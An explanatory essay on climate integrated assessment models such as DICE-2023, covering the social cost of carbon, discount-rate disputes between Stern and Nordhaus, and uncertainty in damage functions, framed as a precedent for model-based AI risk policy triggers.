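# Climate integrated assessment models as a precedent for setting policy thresholds from models

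## What are integrated assessment models, and what kinds of policy number come out of them?

An integrated assessment model is a computer model that combines an economic model with a simple climate model to compare policies. A researcher enters assumptions about population, technology and economic growth and chooses a policy, such as a tax on carbon dioxide. The model then projects emissions, temperature and income over decades or centuries. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, define the class more loosely, as approaches that integrate knowledge from two or more domains in a single framework. Similar models exist for air pollution and water use, but climate is by far the most common subject. Governments have used these models for about three decades to put a price on carbon and to judge temperature targets.

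### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a sum of money

A power company that burns coal pays for the coal, the boiler and the staff, but not for the harm done by the carbon dioxide it emits. The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so each ton adds to warming everywhere. The resulting poorer harvests, flooded coasts and deaths from heat fall on people who had no part in the sale, many of them not yet born. Economists call this harm an external cost. Because the price of electricity leaves it out, people buy more coal power than they would if the price included it. In the 1920s, the British economist A. C. Pigou formulated the standard remedy, which is to charge each emitter a price equal to the harm. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018) traces the modern case for a carbon tax back to this idea. The Academy wrote it for that year's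 economics prize, which went to Paul Romer and to William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the first climate integrated assessment model.

Pigou's remedy does not specify how large the price should be. Setting it for carbon dioxide requires a chain of estimates from different sciences.

The chain starts with the economy, where people produce goods using labor, machines and energy, and the use of fossil energy causes emissions. A carbon module tracks the emitted gas as it moves between the air, the plants and surface ocean, and the deep ocean, and calculates the concentration that remains in the air. A climate module uses that concentration to calculate how much extra heat the planet retains and how far the average temperature rises, with a lag because the deep ocean warms slowly. An equation called the damage function then converts the temperature rise into a loss of economic output.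 In the 2023 version of Nordhaus's model, 3°C of warming above the pre-industrial level causes a loss equal to about 3 percent of world output. That figure includes some losses outside markets, such as damage to health, which the modelers convert into an equivalent loss of output. The total loss feeds back into the economic module, where a smaller economy emits a little less.

Policy enters the model through emissions. A tax that makes fossil energy more expensive lowers emissions, which changes every later step in the model. Cutting emissions also uses up some economic output, so researchers can compare runs with and without the tax to see both what the policy costs and how much harm it prevents.

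The climate half of such a model is much cruder than the models climate scientists use. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2018), in its scientific background paper for the prize, explains that what a household saves today depends on the prices and interest rates it expects in all later years, so the modeler has to solve for every year at once. The motion of air doesn't depend on expectations, so a climate scientist can calculate it one step at a time. A full climate model tied to a forward-looking economy would be too large to solve, so Nordhaus condensed the climate and the carbon cycle into a few nearly linear equations. The resulting model is also fast enough that Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023), in *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, could run it with 1,001 different settings of a climate module, all consistent with past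 warming, to see how far uncertainty about the climate alone moves the results.

A ton of carbon dioxide does harm for a long time because the gas stays in the air for about a hundred years on average (Weyant 2014, *Integrated assessment of climate change*). To add a loss in 2030 to a loss in 2130, economists apply a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they scale down future gains and losses to compare them with present ones. At 3 percent a year, $1,000 of harm a century from now counts as about $52 today, and at 1 percent it counts as about $370. A modeler can base the rate on how much people save and bequeath, or on an ethical view of what people today owe later generations. The Academy's background paper treats both as possible choices.

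A modeler can use a damage function and a discount rate to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the present value, in dollars, of all future harm from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. A related number is the optimal carbon price. Weyant distinguishes the two by the emissions path on which they are measured. US regulators have generally measured the social cost of carbon on a path with no new climate policy, while the optimal price is measured on the path where cutting the last ton costs exactly as much as the harm that ton would have done. On that path the two numbers are normally equal, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) explains for Nordhaus's model, and a tax at that level is the one Pigou's remedy calls for.

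### Two families of model

The term "integrated assessment model" covers two kinds of model, which differ mainly in whether they include climate harm as a cost. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, a glossary from the United Nations panel that reviews climate research for governments, lists both under that term.

A cost-benefit model puts a money value on climate harm and looks for the policy that best balances that harm against the cost of preventing it. These models are small enough to run in a spreadsheet. According to Weyant, three of them are behind nearly all the published estimates of an optimal carbon price. Nordhaus developed DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which represents the world as a single economy producing a single good. It treats emission cuts as an investment, in which society consumes less now to have a less damaged economy later. FUND, which Richard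 Tol developed, later with David Anthoff, takes economic growth as given and calculates harm separately for agriculture, health, sea level rise and several other sectors in 16 regions. PAGE, which Chris Hope developed at Cambridge University, also takes growth as given and emphasizes uncertainty. Thirty-one of its inputs are ranges of possible values, and some of its runs include a sudden catastrophic loss.

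A process-based model has detailed energy and land systems, and researchers mostly use it to find the cheapest way to meet a given target. Examples include MESSAGE, GCAM, REMIND-MAgPIE and IMAGE, which comes from the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2018), an explainer for lay readers, describes how the energy part of IMAGE works. Population and income drive the demand for energy, and the relative costs of coal plants, wind turbines and other sources determine which of them meet it. Some process-based models solve the whole century at once, as if every investor knew the future. Others solve one period at a time, so a coal plant that looks sensible in one decade can turn out to be a mistake in the next.

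According to the IAMC, the consortium of the groups that build these detailed models, few of them have a damage function. The rest calculate warming but not the income lost to it, so researchers cannot use them to weigh the harm from warming against the cost of limiting it. Instead, researchers usually impose a limit from outside the model, for instance on total emissions over the century, and calculate the cheapest path that stays within it.

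Both families of model produce a carbon price, but the two kinds of price are easily confused. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* describes the contrast in terms of the temperature limit, which is a result in a cost-benefit model and an input to a model that seeks the cheapest route to a target. The price from DICE measures the harm from emissions, while a process-based model produces a target-consistent price, which is the cost of the last cut needed to meet an emissions target chosen beforehand. The target-consistent price would be the same if warming turned out to be twice as harmful. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Chapter 03* reports target-consistent prices for 2030 of about $90 a ton in pathways that are likely to limit warming to 2°C, and about $220 in pathways that limit it to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

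The two families also overlap in practice. Barrage and Nordhaus used runs of process-based models to set the cost of eliminating the last emissions in DICE. A modeler can also give DICE a target. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows four runs that Nordhaus made with one version of it. The first had no new climate policy. The second found the tax with the best balance at a conventional discount rate, starting at around $30 a ton. The third also looked for the best balance but gave much more weight to future generations, and the fourth held warming below 2.5°C at the lowest cost. The tax was six to eight times higher in these last two runs. All four runs used the same physics, so the differences in the tax came entirely from the goal Nordhaus set and the weight he gave to future generations.

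Both approaches go back to Nordhaus. In the mid-1970s, when there were no overall estimates of what warming would cost, he built a model of world energy supply with seven reservoirs of carbon and calculated the cheapest way to keep the concentration of carbon dioxide under a fixed limit. He noted that the exercise was not meant to settle how much climate change to allow. His DICE model, from around 1990, added a climate model and a damage function, which made it possible to compare the harm from warming with the cost of avoiding it. Other groups were extending energy models over the same years. *Assessment of mitigation strategies as tools for risk management under future uncertainties* recounts that the Edmonds–Reilly model supplied results for the IPCC's first assessment report. Several energy models of that period later added land use, food and water and became today's large process-based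 models.

### Weight, goal and trigger

A government that has a number from a model can use it as a weight, as a goal or as a trigger.

A weight is a number that is added up with others, and the social cost of carbon is the standard example. Suppose a rule on refrigerators would prevent a million tons of emissions at a net cost of $30 million to buyers and manufacturers. At $40 a ton, the climate benefit is $40 million, which exceeds the cost. At $20 a ton, the benefit is only $20 million, and the rule costs more than it gains. Weyant explains that US agencies have to assess the costs and benefits of major regulations in roughly this way, although a regulation generally does not have to pass the test to take effect.

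A goal is a state of the world that policymakers try to reach or stay within. The best-known climate goal, set in the 2015 Paris Agreement, is to keep warming well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. A cost-benefit model can produce a goal, which is the peak temperature on its best path, but modelers have to give a process-based model a goal before they run it.

A trigger is a level above which somebody has a duty to act. Neither the social cost of carbon nor the Paris limit is a trigger. A law would create a climate trigger if, for example, it required a country to close all its coal plants as soon as an official model projected losses above 5 percent of national output.

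Mistakes in the number have different consequences in each case. If a carbon tax is $40 a ton but the true harm is $60, the error matters only for emissions cuts that cost between $40 and $60 a ton. A company that can cut emissions for $25 a ton will do so at either price, and one whose cuts would cost $90 won't make them at either price. For each cut in between, the loss to society is at most $20 a ton. If such cuts are spread evenly over the range, halving the error halves both the number of wrong decisions and the average loss on each, so the total loss falls to a quarter. A very wrong price does serious damage, but even then companies make the right decisions about the cheapest and most expensive cuts.

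An error in a goal carries over into everything planners calculate from it. The IPCC's carbon price for 2030 more than doubles when the target is half a degree lower. But policymakers have decades to revise a temperature goal, and a world that exceeds it by a tenth of a degree still avoids most of the warming the goal was meant to prevent.

The coal law involves only one decision. If the model estimates the loss at 4.9 percent, every plant stays open, but if a researcher revises one assumption and the estimate rises to 5.1 percent, every plant closes. An error this small does little harm if the legislature chose the threshold well, so that closing the plants and keeping them open are about equally good at 5 percent. But if the model is wrong by a factor of three, the country either pays the entire cost of closing plants it should have kept or suffers all the harm that closing them would have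 prevented, and there are no other decisions for which the same estimate led to the right choice. The legislature could divide the duty into steps, with some plants closing at 3 percent and more at 5, which would bring the law closer to a price, though each step would still be a trigger with less at stake.

People concerned with AI risk look to the climate record because of proposals for a trigger that would require a developer or regulator to restrict an AI system once a simulation predicted enough social harm. The AI risk triggers that developers have adopted so far are based mostly on tests of what a system can do. Governments have some thirty years of experience acting on modeled climate harm, most of which was still in the future when they had to decide.

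## How does a model turn a ton of carbon dioxide into a price?

DICE-2023 is small enough to describe almost in full. The model, whose final version Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024, simulates the world economy from 2020 in five-year steps. The two decisions at each step are how much output people invest instead of consuming and what share of emissions they cut. Equations or the modelers' projections determine everything else. A solver searches for the path of investment and emissions cuts with the highest total welfare. To see where current policies lead, the modeler fixes the cuts in advance and the solver finds only the investment.

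### The equations of DICE-2023

Total welfare, W, is a sum over all periods:

W = Σ L × U(c) × Π, where U(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

L is population, c is consumption per person, and Π is the discount factor, the weight each period gets in the sum. The function U converts consumption into well-being. Its parameter η, the elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption, determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. For someone who consumes twice as much, an extra dollar does half as much good if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

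What people can consume or invest is output, Q, after two deductions:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of machines and buildings, and A is productivity. Ω is the share of output lost to climate change, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. Population and productivity follow paths set beforehand, with population rising from 7.75 billion toward a limit of 10.8 billion. The 1992 version of DICE projected world output of $109 trillion for 2100, while a 2023 draft of the current version projected $774 trillion. Part of the increase comes from a new way of converting currencies, but the modelers Barrage and Nordhaus call the history of these projections "a complete disaster". Growth affects the carbon price because the model expresses climate losses as a share of output, and the same share of a bigger economy is more money.

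Emissions come from output and from land use:

emissions = (σ × output + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

In 2020, σ was 0.291 tons of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output. It falls by 1.5 percent a year at first, even without climate policy, because technology improves. Deforestation and other land use added 5.9 billion tons. The control rate, μ, is the share of emissions that policy prevents. Barrage and Nordhaus put it at 5 percent for 2020, equivalent to a worldwide carbon price of about $6 a ton. The equation then gives emissions of about 43 billion tons for the year. Methane and the other warming gases have a separate equation with the same μ.

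The carbon module divides each ton among four pools that empty at different speeds. The pools don't correspond to real places such as forests or layers of the ocean. Barrage and Nordhaus adapted the module from the climate model FaIR. Smith and colleagues list FaIR's standard values, which put about 22 percent of a ton in a pool that in practice never empties. Another 22 percent stays in the air for 394 years on average, 28 percent for 37 years and the last 28 percent for 4 years, so a single average lifetime describes the ton only roughly. The lifetimes lengthen as land and sea fill up with carbon, an effect missing from earlier versions of DICE. In a comparison of detailed carbon models, 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a pulse fifty times as large.

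The temperature module calculates warming from the concentration of carbon dioxide. Each doubling of the concentration traps the same additional heat, so the second hundred billion tons warms the planet slightly less than the first. A doubling eventually raises the temperature by 3°C. About 1.7°C of that comes with a lag of roughly four years, and the remaining 1.3°C with a lag of more than two centuries.

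Researchers can check this half of the model against much larger ones. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (Scheidegger, 2026), a graduate lecture script, describes how Doris Folini and coworkers did this for the 2016 version. They simulated adding a pulse of carbon and, separately, suddenly quadrupling the carbon dioxide concentration, then compared the responses with those of full climate models. The 2016 version kept too much carbon in the air, and they corrected the error.

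The damage function comes next:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is warming above the pre-industrial level in degrees Celsius. The equation gives a loss of 0.8 percent of output at 1.5°C, about 3 percent at 3°C and 7 percent at 4.5°C, although Barrage and Nordhaus fitted it only to temperatures up to 4°C. The coefficient combines a survey of published damage studies, an allowance for tipping points and an addition based on the modelers' judgment. Because T is squared, each further increase in warming reduces output by more than the last. An extra tenth of a degree reduces it by about 0.1 percent at 1.5°C and 0.2 percent at 3°C. Damage in a given year depends only on that year's temperature, so a year at 3°C does the same harm whether the warming was fast or slow.

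The final equation gives the cost of cutting emissions:

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

In 2020, θ was 0.109, so eliminating all emissions at once would have cost 10.9 percent of world output. Eliminating half would have cost 1.8 percent, and the first tenth only 0.03 percent. The value of θ depends on the price of a "backstop", a technology that can replace all fossil fuels at a high cost. As Scheidegger explains, the modeler chooses θ so that cutting the last ton costs exactly the backstop price. With an exponent of 2.6, the carbon price needed for any smaller cut is the backstop price times μ^1.6. Barrage and Nordhaus assume a backstop price of $515 a ton in 2050. A cut of 39 percent in that year requires a carbon price of about $115, the figure they report for their cost-benefit run. A cut of 55 percent requires about $200, as in their run with a 2°C limit.

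In the model, the cost of eliminating all emissions falls on a fixed schedule, reaching 2.7 percent of output by 2100. A higher carbon price does not change that schedule, although in reality it would probably speed up invention, as Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge.

### Adding one ton

Researchers can calculate the social cost of carbon by the pulse method. They run the model and record consumption in every year, then add one ton of carbon dioxide to the emissions of, say, 2020 and run it again. In the second run, the extra carbon makes the planet slightly warmer, and people consume slightly less in nearly every later year. The researchers multiply each year's difference in consumption by that year's discount factor and add up the results to get the social cost of carbon. Because the effect of a single ton can disappear in rounding errors, they often add a much larger pulse and divide the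 total by the number of tons.

Barrage and Nordhaus calculate the same quantity without running the model a second time. When the solver finishes, it also outputs how much total welfare would change if emissions were one ton higher, and how much if consumption were one dollar higher. Dividing the first number by the second gives the harm, in dollars, from one more ton.

The estimated social cost of carbon under current policies is $66 for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2019 dollars. On the path with the best balance of costs and benefits it is $50, because the world is cooler on that path and an extra ton does less damage. The cost rises over time, reaching $175 for a ton emitted in 2050 under current policies, because the planet will already be hotter by then and the economy much larger.

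A short hand calculation shows where a number of this size comes from. It is a rough example, not a result from the paper. Besides the damage function, it uses the IPCC's central estimate that each trillion tons of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45°C. It also assumes world output of $140 trillion, close to the $136 trillion that the emissions equation of DICE-2023 implies for 2020, and present warming of 1.5°C, slightly above the 1.43°C that the Barrage and Nordhaus draft gives for 2025.

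At 1.5°C, the damage function rises at a rate of 2 × 0.003467 × 1.5, or 1.04 percent of output per degree. In a $140 trillion economy, that is $1.46 trillion a year per degree. One ton adds 0.45 trillionths of a degree, so it reduces output by about $0.66 a year.

The loss continues for centuries. Land and sea gradually absorb some of the carbon, but the deep ocean absorbs less heat as it warms, and the two effects on temperature roughly cancel. The loss also grows with the economy, because it is a share of output. A yearly loss that starts at $0.66 and grows forever has a present value of $0.66 divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. The ton therefore costs $33 if the discount rate exceeds growth by two percentage points, and $66 if it exceeds growth by one. Losses more than a century away make up 14 percent of the $33 and 37 percent of the $66.

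The shortcut's most important omission is further warming. It holds the temperature at 1.5°C, but in the DICE baseline warming reaches 3.6°C by 2100, a rise of about 0.03°C a year. Each ton does more harm every year as the temperature rises, and if the rise continued at that pace, the $33 would double to about $66. The match with the published figure is partly luck, because the shortcut also assumes that each ton causes its full warming immediately and that growth and the discount rate stay constant forever. It also ignores uncertainty and the investment lost when damage makes the economy poorer.

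### The discount rate

Barrage and Nordhaus repeated their calculation with five constant discount rates and let the solver find the best policy for each.

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon in 2020 |
|---|---|
| 5% | $32 |
| 4% | $49 |
| 3% | $87 |
| 2% | $176 |
| 1% | $485 |

The highest price is fifteen times the lowest. By comparison, tripling the damage function raised the price on the best path from $50 to $124, or about two and a half times. Other models give similar prices at the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, which describes a newer model called GIVE, reports a mean of $185 at a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, with results ranging from $44 to $413.

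Economists usually derive the rate from a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and η is the elasticity from the welfare function. The product η × g accounts for people getting richer as the economy grows, which makes an extra dollar do less good. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year and η is 2, an extra dollar does about 4 percent less good each year. The other term, ρ, is the rate of pure time preference, which gives later well-being less weight just because it is later.

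The best-known dispute over these parameters followed the *Stern Review*, Nicholas Stern's report on the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent, this gives the rate of 1.4 percent that *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) cites. In a 2008 book, Nordhaus chose values to match market data. According to Pindyck's *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, which gives a rate of 5.5 percent with growth of 2 percent. A harm of $1,000 a century from now counts as about $249 today at Stern's rate and less than $5 at Nordhaus's.

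Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT and a severe critic of these models, puts the resulting social cost of carbon above $200 for Stern and at around $20 or less for Nordhaus. The two works give lower figures, about $85 for Stern and about $8 for Nordhaus after conversion to tons of carbon dioxide. In both cases, Stern's price is roughly ten times Nordhaus's.

The rough formula from the worked example shows how the rates produce such a difference. If population is constant, output grows as fast as consumption per person, and the gap between the discount rate and growth is 3.5 points for Nordhaus. Dividing $0.66 by 3.5 percent gives about $19. For Stern, the gap is only 0.1 points, because with η at 1 the growth term in the discount rate cancels the growth of the loss, leaving only time preference. The formula then gives more than $650. Over 80 percent of that comes from losses more than two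 centuries away, so the result depends heavily on how far ahead the modeler counts losses.

Stern's discount rate was low but not close to zero. Quiggin complained in *reviewing the stern review again* (2006) that a *New York Times* article had confused the rate of time preference with the discount rate for money. Under Stern's assumptions, losing 1 percent of income is equally bad whenever it happens and whoever bears it. A fixed sum still counts for less in the future because it is a smaller percentage of a larger income.

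Discounting explains only part of the difference in price. Pindyck points out that Stern and Nordhaus also disagreed about temperature, damage and the cost of cutting emissions, and that each would have come close to the other's price with the other's inputs. But in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) argued that the discounting was decisive. He said that Stern's case for extreme immediate action depended on combining a near-zero rate of time preference with a particular utility function, and would not hold under more conventional assumptions.

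### Ethics or market data?

The ethical case starts from ρ, the rate of time preference. Dying in a heat wave in 2120 is as bad for the victim as dying in one in 2020, and a date of birth seems a poor reason to give a life less weight. People not yet born also have no say in the decision and cannot bid in today's markets. On this view, a high ρ is itself a moral position, and an unattractive one. Dietz, Hope and Stern (2007) describe one group of people who accept the science and the likelihood of heavy costs but do not care much about what happens later.

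Choosing a low ρ still leaves η to be chosen, and ethical arguments about η can favor a higher discount rate. η determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer, and it also expresses how much a society minds inequality between generations. If future people will be richer, someone who dislikes inequality has a reason to ask the present generation to sacrifice less for them. Pindyck considers values of about 1 to 3 reasonable for policy. Raising Stern's η from 1 to 2, with everything else unchanged, lifts the discount rate from 1.4 to 2.7 percent. η raises the rate only if people get richer. If climate change made them poorer than they are today, g would be negative, and the same η would lower the rate.

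People who favor basing the discount rate on market data treat a cut in emissions as one investment among many. Suppose a government can spend $1,000 on preventing emissions or put it into projects that earn 5.5 percent a year. After a century, the projects would be worth about $211,000. If the emissions cut prevents less harm than that, people a century from now would be better off with the other projects, but a low discount rate would lead the government to choose the cut anyway. Market rates also come from what people do with their savings, so they depend less on the modeler's own moral views.

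The argument works only if somebody makes the alternative investment and every generation in between leaves the returns invested, which no institution guarantees. The money may also be poor compensation. *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) added changing relative prices to DICE. Manufactured goods can keep growing more plentiful while coral reefs cannot, so over time a reef becomes more valuable relative to the goods. This increase offsets some of the discounting, so a rate that looks right for manufactured goods can be too high for a forest.

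Markets also supply more than one rate. Barrage and Nordhaus take 2 percent as the return on a safe investment and add 5 points for the risk of the economy as a whole, for a total of 7 percent. The higher rate is appropriate for emissions cuts if they prevent the most harm when the economy is booming, because they then share its risks, and the safe rate is appropriate if their benefits are unrelated to the state of the economy. Barrage and Nordhaus assume a case halfway between, which gives their near-term rate of 4.5 percent, and concede that the evidence for this is thin. In their draft a year earlier, they derived the same 4.5 percent from the Ramsey rule alone, with ρ at 1 percent, η at 1.5 and no allowance for risk.

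Both positions have consequences that their supporters would find hard to accept. In a hypothetical case, the world consumes $100 trillion a year, and a flaw in the climate will cost 0.1 percent of consumption every year, starting in two hundred years and lasting forever. With Stern's parameters, it would be worth giving up more than $80 trillion today to remove the flaw, to benefit people several times richer than those paying. With Nordhaus's parameters, it would be worth about $3 billion, even though consumption would have grown so much by the time the losses began that they would exceed $5 trillion a year.

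The market-data approach is the stronger of the two for projects that last a few decades, because investors trade at observable rates over that period and the people who pay are often the ones who benefit. Over two centuries there is little market evidence, and the ethical question is harder to avoid. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, took a middle position. He doubted Stern's very low rate but thought economists were much less certain about the right rate than they had assumed.

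Uncertainty about the discount rate lowers the effective rate below the average of the possible rates. Suppose the correct rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. A thousand dollars a century from now is then worth either $370 or about $8 today, which averages $189. A single rate of 1.7 percent gives the same value, while the average rate is 3 percent. Nearly all of the expected value comes from the possibility that the rate is low, because at 5 percent the money is worth so little today. Barrage and Nordhaus build a version of this effect into DICE-2023, where uncertainty about growth lowers the discount rate.

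Pindyck concludes that time preference is a policy parameter, which politicians may set to be positive, zero or even negative, and that economists have little to say about which is right. Better climate measurements would not settle the choice. If a law required some action once the social cost of carbon passed $100, DICE-2023 would trigger it at a discount rate of 2 percent but not at 3 percent, even though both runs use the same equations for climate, damage and cost.

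## Is the damage function arbitrary?

A damage function is a claim that people will lose a certain share of their output at a certain temperature. Evidence could in principle refute that claim, whereas no measurement can prove a discount rate wrong, because the rate is partly a moral choice. In 2013, Pindyck argued that economists had almost no evidence about damages. He wrote that modelers had simply made up their damage functions and that the models gave a false impression of knowledge.

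### Pindyck's charge

Economic theory does not specify how output should fall as temperature rises. The 2008 version of DICE divided output by 1 + aT + bT², where T is warming and a and b are fixed numbers. Weitzman had suggested an exponential curve that gives larger losses at high temperatures. Pindyck found nothing in economics that favored either equation. Tol introduced some of FUND's equations with the words "The assumed model is" and at one point called the model ad hoc, although its separate equations for each sector look more solid.

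Modelers cannot get the values of a and b from data either. Economists have measured how crops and death rates respond to weather, but only over short periods and for small changes in temperature. No one has observed an economy over the 20 or 50 years after a 5°C rise. According to Pindyck, most modelers therefore chose values that produce losses in line with common opinion: almost none at 1°C, 1 or 2 percent at 2°C, and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4°C.

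Common opinion about climate damages came partly from the models themselves. To support his 2008 damage function, Nordhaus cited an IPCC statement that 4°C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of world output. The IPCC had taken that range from its own survey of integrated assessment models.

Modelers then used the curve at temperatures far above those they had fitted it to. Pindyck thought the guesswork might do little harm at 2 or 3°C, where economists roughly agreed that losses would be small, although he added that they could all be wrong. He called it meaningless to plug 5 or 7°C into the curve. But he thought the extreme cases mattered most, because even a small chance of a catastrophic loss can greatly raise the social cost of carbon.

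Some modelers handle the uncertainty by replacing each fixed number with a range and running the model thousands of times. Pindyck rejects this approach in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015). He had earlier found that three plausible probability distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid it. Varying a and b also does not show whether the equation should contain T² or T³.

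### How DICE-2023 arrives at 3.12 percent

Barrage and Nordhaus base their current damage function on an estimated loss of 3.12 percent of output at 3°C of warming, which they add up from three parts. A synthesis of published damage studies gives 1.62 percent, up from 1.22 percent in the previous version. Those studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. A separate study of tipping points, the levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, adds 1 percent. The modelers add the last 0.5 percent on their own judgment, to allow for general uncertainty, harm that nobody has reliably measured and research too new for the synthesis. Dividing the total by 3² gives the coefficient in the equation, 0.003467.

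About half of the loss therefore comes from a body of literature, a third from one study and a sixth from judgment. "Made up" is too harsh a description, since a reader can see and replace each part. But Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner also surveyed the literature, and their preferred estimates, as Barrage and Nordhaus summarize them, put the loss at about 9 percent at 3°C. Barrage and Nordhaus have reservations about the sample and methods but accept the figure as a reasonable, more pessimistic alternative. So economists' estimates differ by a factor of three at 3°C, where Pindyck thought economists more or less agreed.

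The loss at every temperature other than 3°C follows from the decision to square T, which Barrage and Nordhaus base on recent reviews. If they had kept the 3.12 percent loss at 3°C but cubed T, the loss would be 25 percent instead of 12.5 at 6°C, and 0.4 percent instead of 0.8 at 1.5°C. At 1.5°C, warming reduces output at a rate of 0.8 percent per degree on the cubic curve and 1.0 percent on the squared one, and the cubic curve is steeper only above 2°C. Replacing the square with a cube therefore raises the estimated loss from extreme warming in the distant future but lowers the estimated harm that a ton of carbon dioxide does in the next few years.

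Barrage and Nordhaus put what they call a warning label on the equation for large temperature increases because the evidence for warming above 4°C is very limited. They consider a range up to 4°C adequate because temperatures in their runs stay within it for the first hundred years. In the April 2023 draft, however, the current-policy run reaches 3.8°C in 2100 and 5.4°C in 2150, so it leaves the range early in the next century.

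The untested part of the curve has little effect on the carbon price at a high discount rate, but a large effect at a rate low enough to give future generations nearly equal weight.

### Curves that agree at 2°C and disagree at 6°C

In 2012 Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, proposed this damage function:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

The squared term behaves much like the one in DICE. The term with the large exponent is negligible at low temperatures and dominates at high ones, and Weitzman set it so that the world loses half its output at 6°C. Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern later used a still steeper curve with the same exponent, which reaches a 50 percent loss at 4°C. Pezzey (2018), in *High unknowability of climate damage valuation means the social cost of carbon*, gives the equation for it. The three curves produce these losses:

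| Warming | DICE-2023 | Weitzman | Dietz and Stern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 3°C | 3.1% | 2.9% | 14% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 8.9% | 50% |
| 5°C | 8.7% | 25% | 81% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50% | 94% |

At 2°C, the DICE, Weitzman, and Dietz and Stern curves lie within one percentage point of each other, and at 3°C the first two still nearly coincide. Even with perfect data up to 3°C, an economist could not choose between those two, although Weitzman's loss at 6°C is four times as large as that of DICE. If a law required some drastic step once a model projected a loss of 10 percent of output, the requirement would take effect at 5.4°C of warming with the DICE curve, 4.1°C with Weitzman's, and 2.8°C with Dietz and Stern's.

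The choice of damage function also affects the carbon price. When Pezzey put the Dietz and Stern curve into the 2016 version of DICE, the social cost of carbon rose from $29 to $156. He also shows how mild the original curve was. With that curve and no further climate policy, DICE projected a peak of 7.2°C in 2270, a temperature the Earth has not regularly reached for about 40 million years, and the loss was 11 percent of output. Consumption per person still grew 40-fold between 2015 and 2400, compared with 53-fold on the model's optimal path.

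Many climate scientists find the 11 percent result absurd, and it is hard to believe, but rejecting it does not establish a loss of 50 or 90 percent. In a passage that Pezzey quotes, Weitzman wrote that neither he nor anyone else had "an objective basis" for the size of losses at high temperatures. His curve is also a guess, and it shows how much the results depend on which curve is assumed.

### How much weight should the worst cases get?

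Weitzman's best-known argument, from 2009, concerns outcomes that are unlikely but disastrous. It draws on a feature of climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. Pindyck presents a simple formula for it:

climate sensitivity = λ₀ / (1 − f)

Here λ₀ is the warming that a doubling of CO₂ would cause without feedbacks, about 1.2°C. The feedback factor f measures how much the warming reinforces itself, for example because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat. If f is 0.6, the sensitivity is 3°C. It rises to 4°C at 0.7, 6°C at 0.8 and 12°C at 0.9. Underestimating f therefore changes the result more than overestimating it by the same amount. Even if scientists' uncertainty about f is symmetrical, their uncertainty about warming has a long upper tail. Statisticians call a tail fat if the probability of more extreme outcomes declines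 more slowly than exponentially.

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with aversion to risk. With η at 2 in the welfare function, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90 percent of their consumption, 10,000 times as much after a loss of 99 percent, and a million times as much after a loss of 99.9 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these losses are one in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 0.1, 1 and 10, and the products keep growing as the losses get worse. The expected value of a dollar saved for the worst cases therefore has no limit, and a cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost anything for protection. If each chance were instead a thousandth of the one before it, the products would be 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the worst cases would add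 little to the expected value.

Pindyck replied that a fat tail does not by itself justify a high value for cutting emissions. One reason is that the total in the example is infinite only because the value of a dollar rises without limit as people approach zero consumption. If that value were capped at 10,000 times today's, the products would be 0.1, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, adding up to about 1.2. The result then depends on the cap, which nobody can measure either. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, accept that Weitzman's theorem is sensitive to such details, but they think a weaker version holds regardless, namely that people who dislike risk will pay a potentially large sum to insure against disaster.

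Some published results already depend heavily on the worst cases. Weyant reports that the optimal carbon price in 100,000 runs of PAGE had a standard deviation of $266 a ton, but $56 without the highest 1 percent of results. He also describes a test by Nordhaus in which damage starts at 1 percent of output at a threshold temperature and rises with the eighth power of warming. If the threshold is 2°C, warming of 3°C reduces output by about 26 percent. With this threshold, the social cost of carbon for 2015 was $1,046 a ton if nobody cut emissions for a hundred years, but $54 if the best policy began at once. With a threshold of 4°C, the two figures were $33 and $19.

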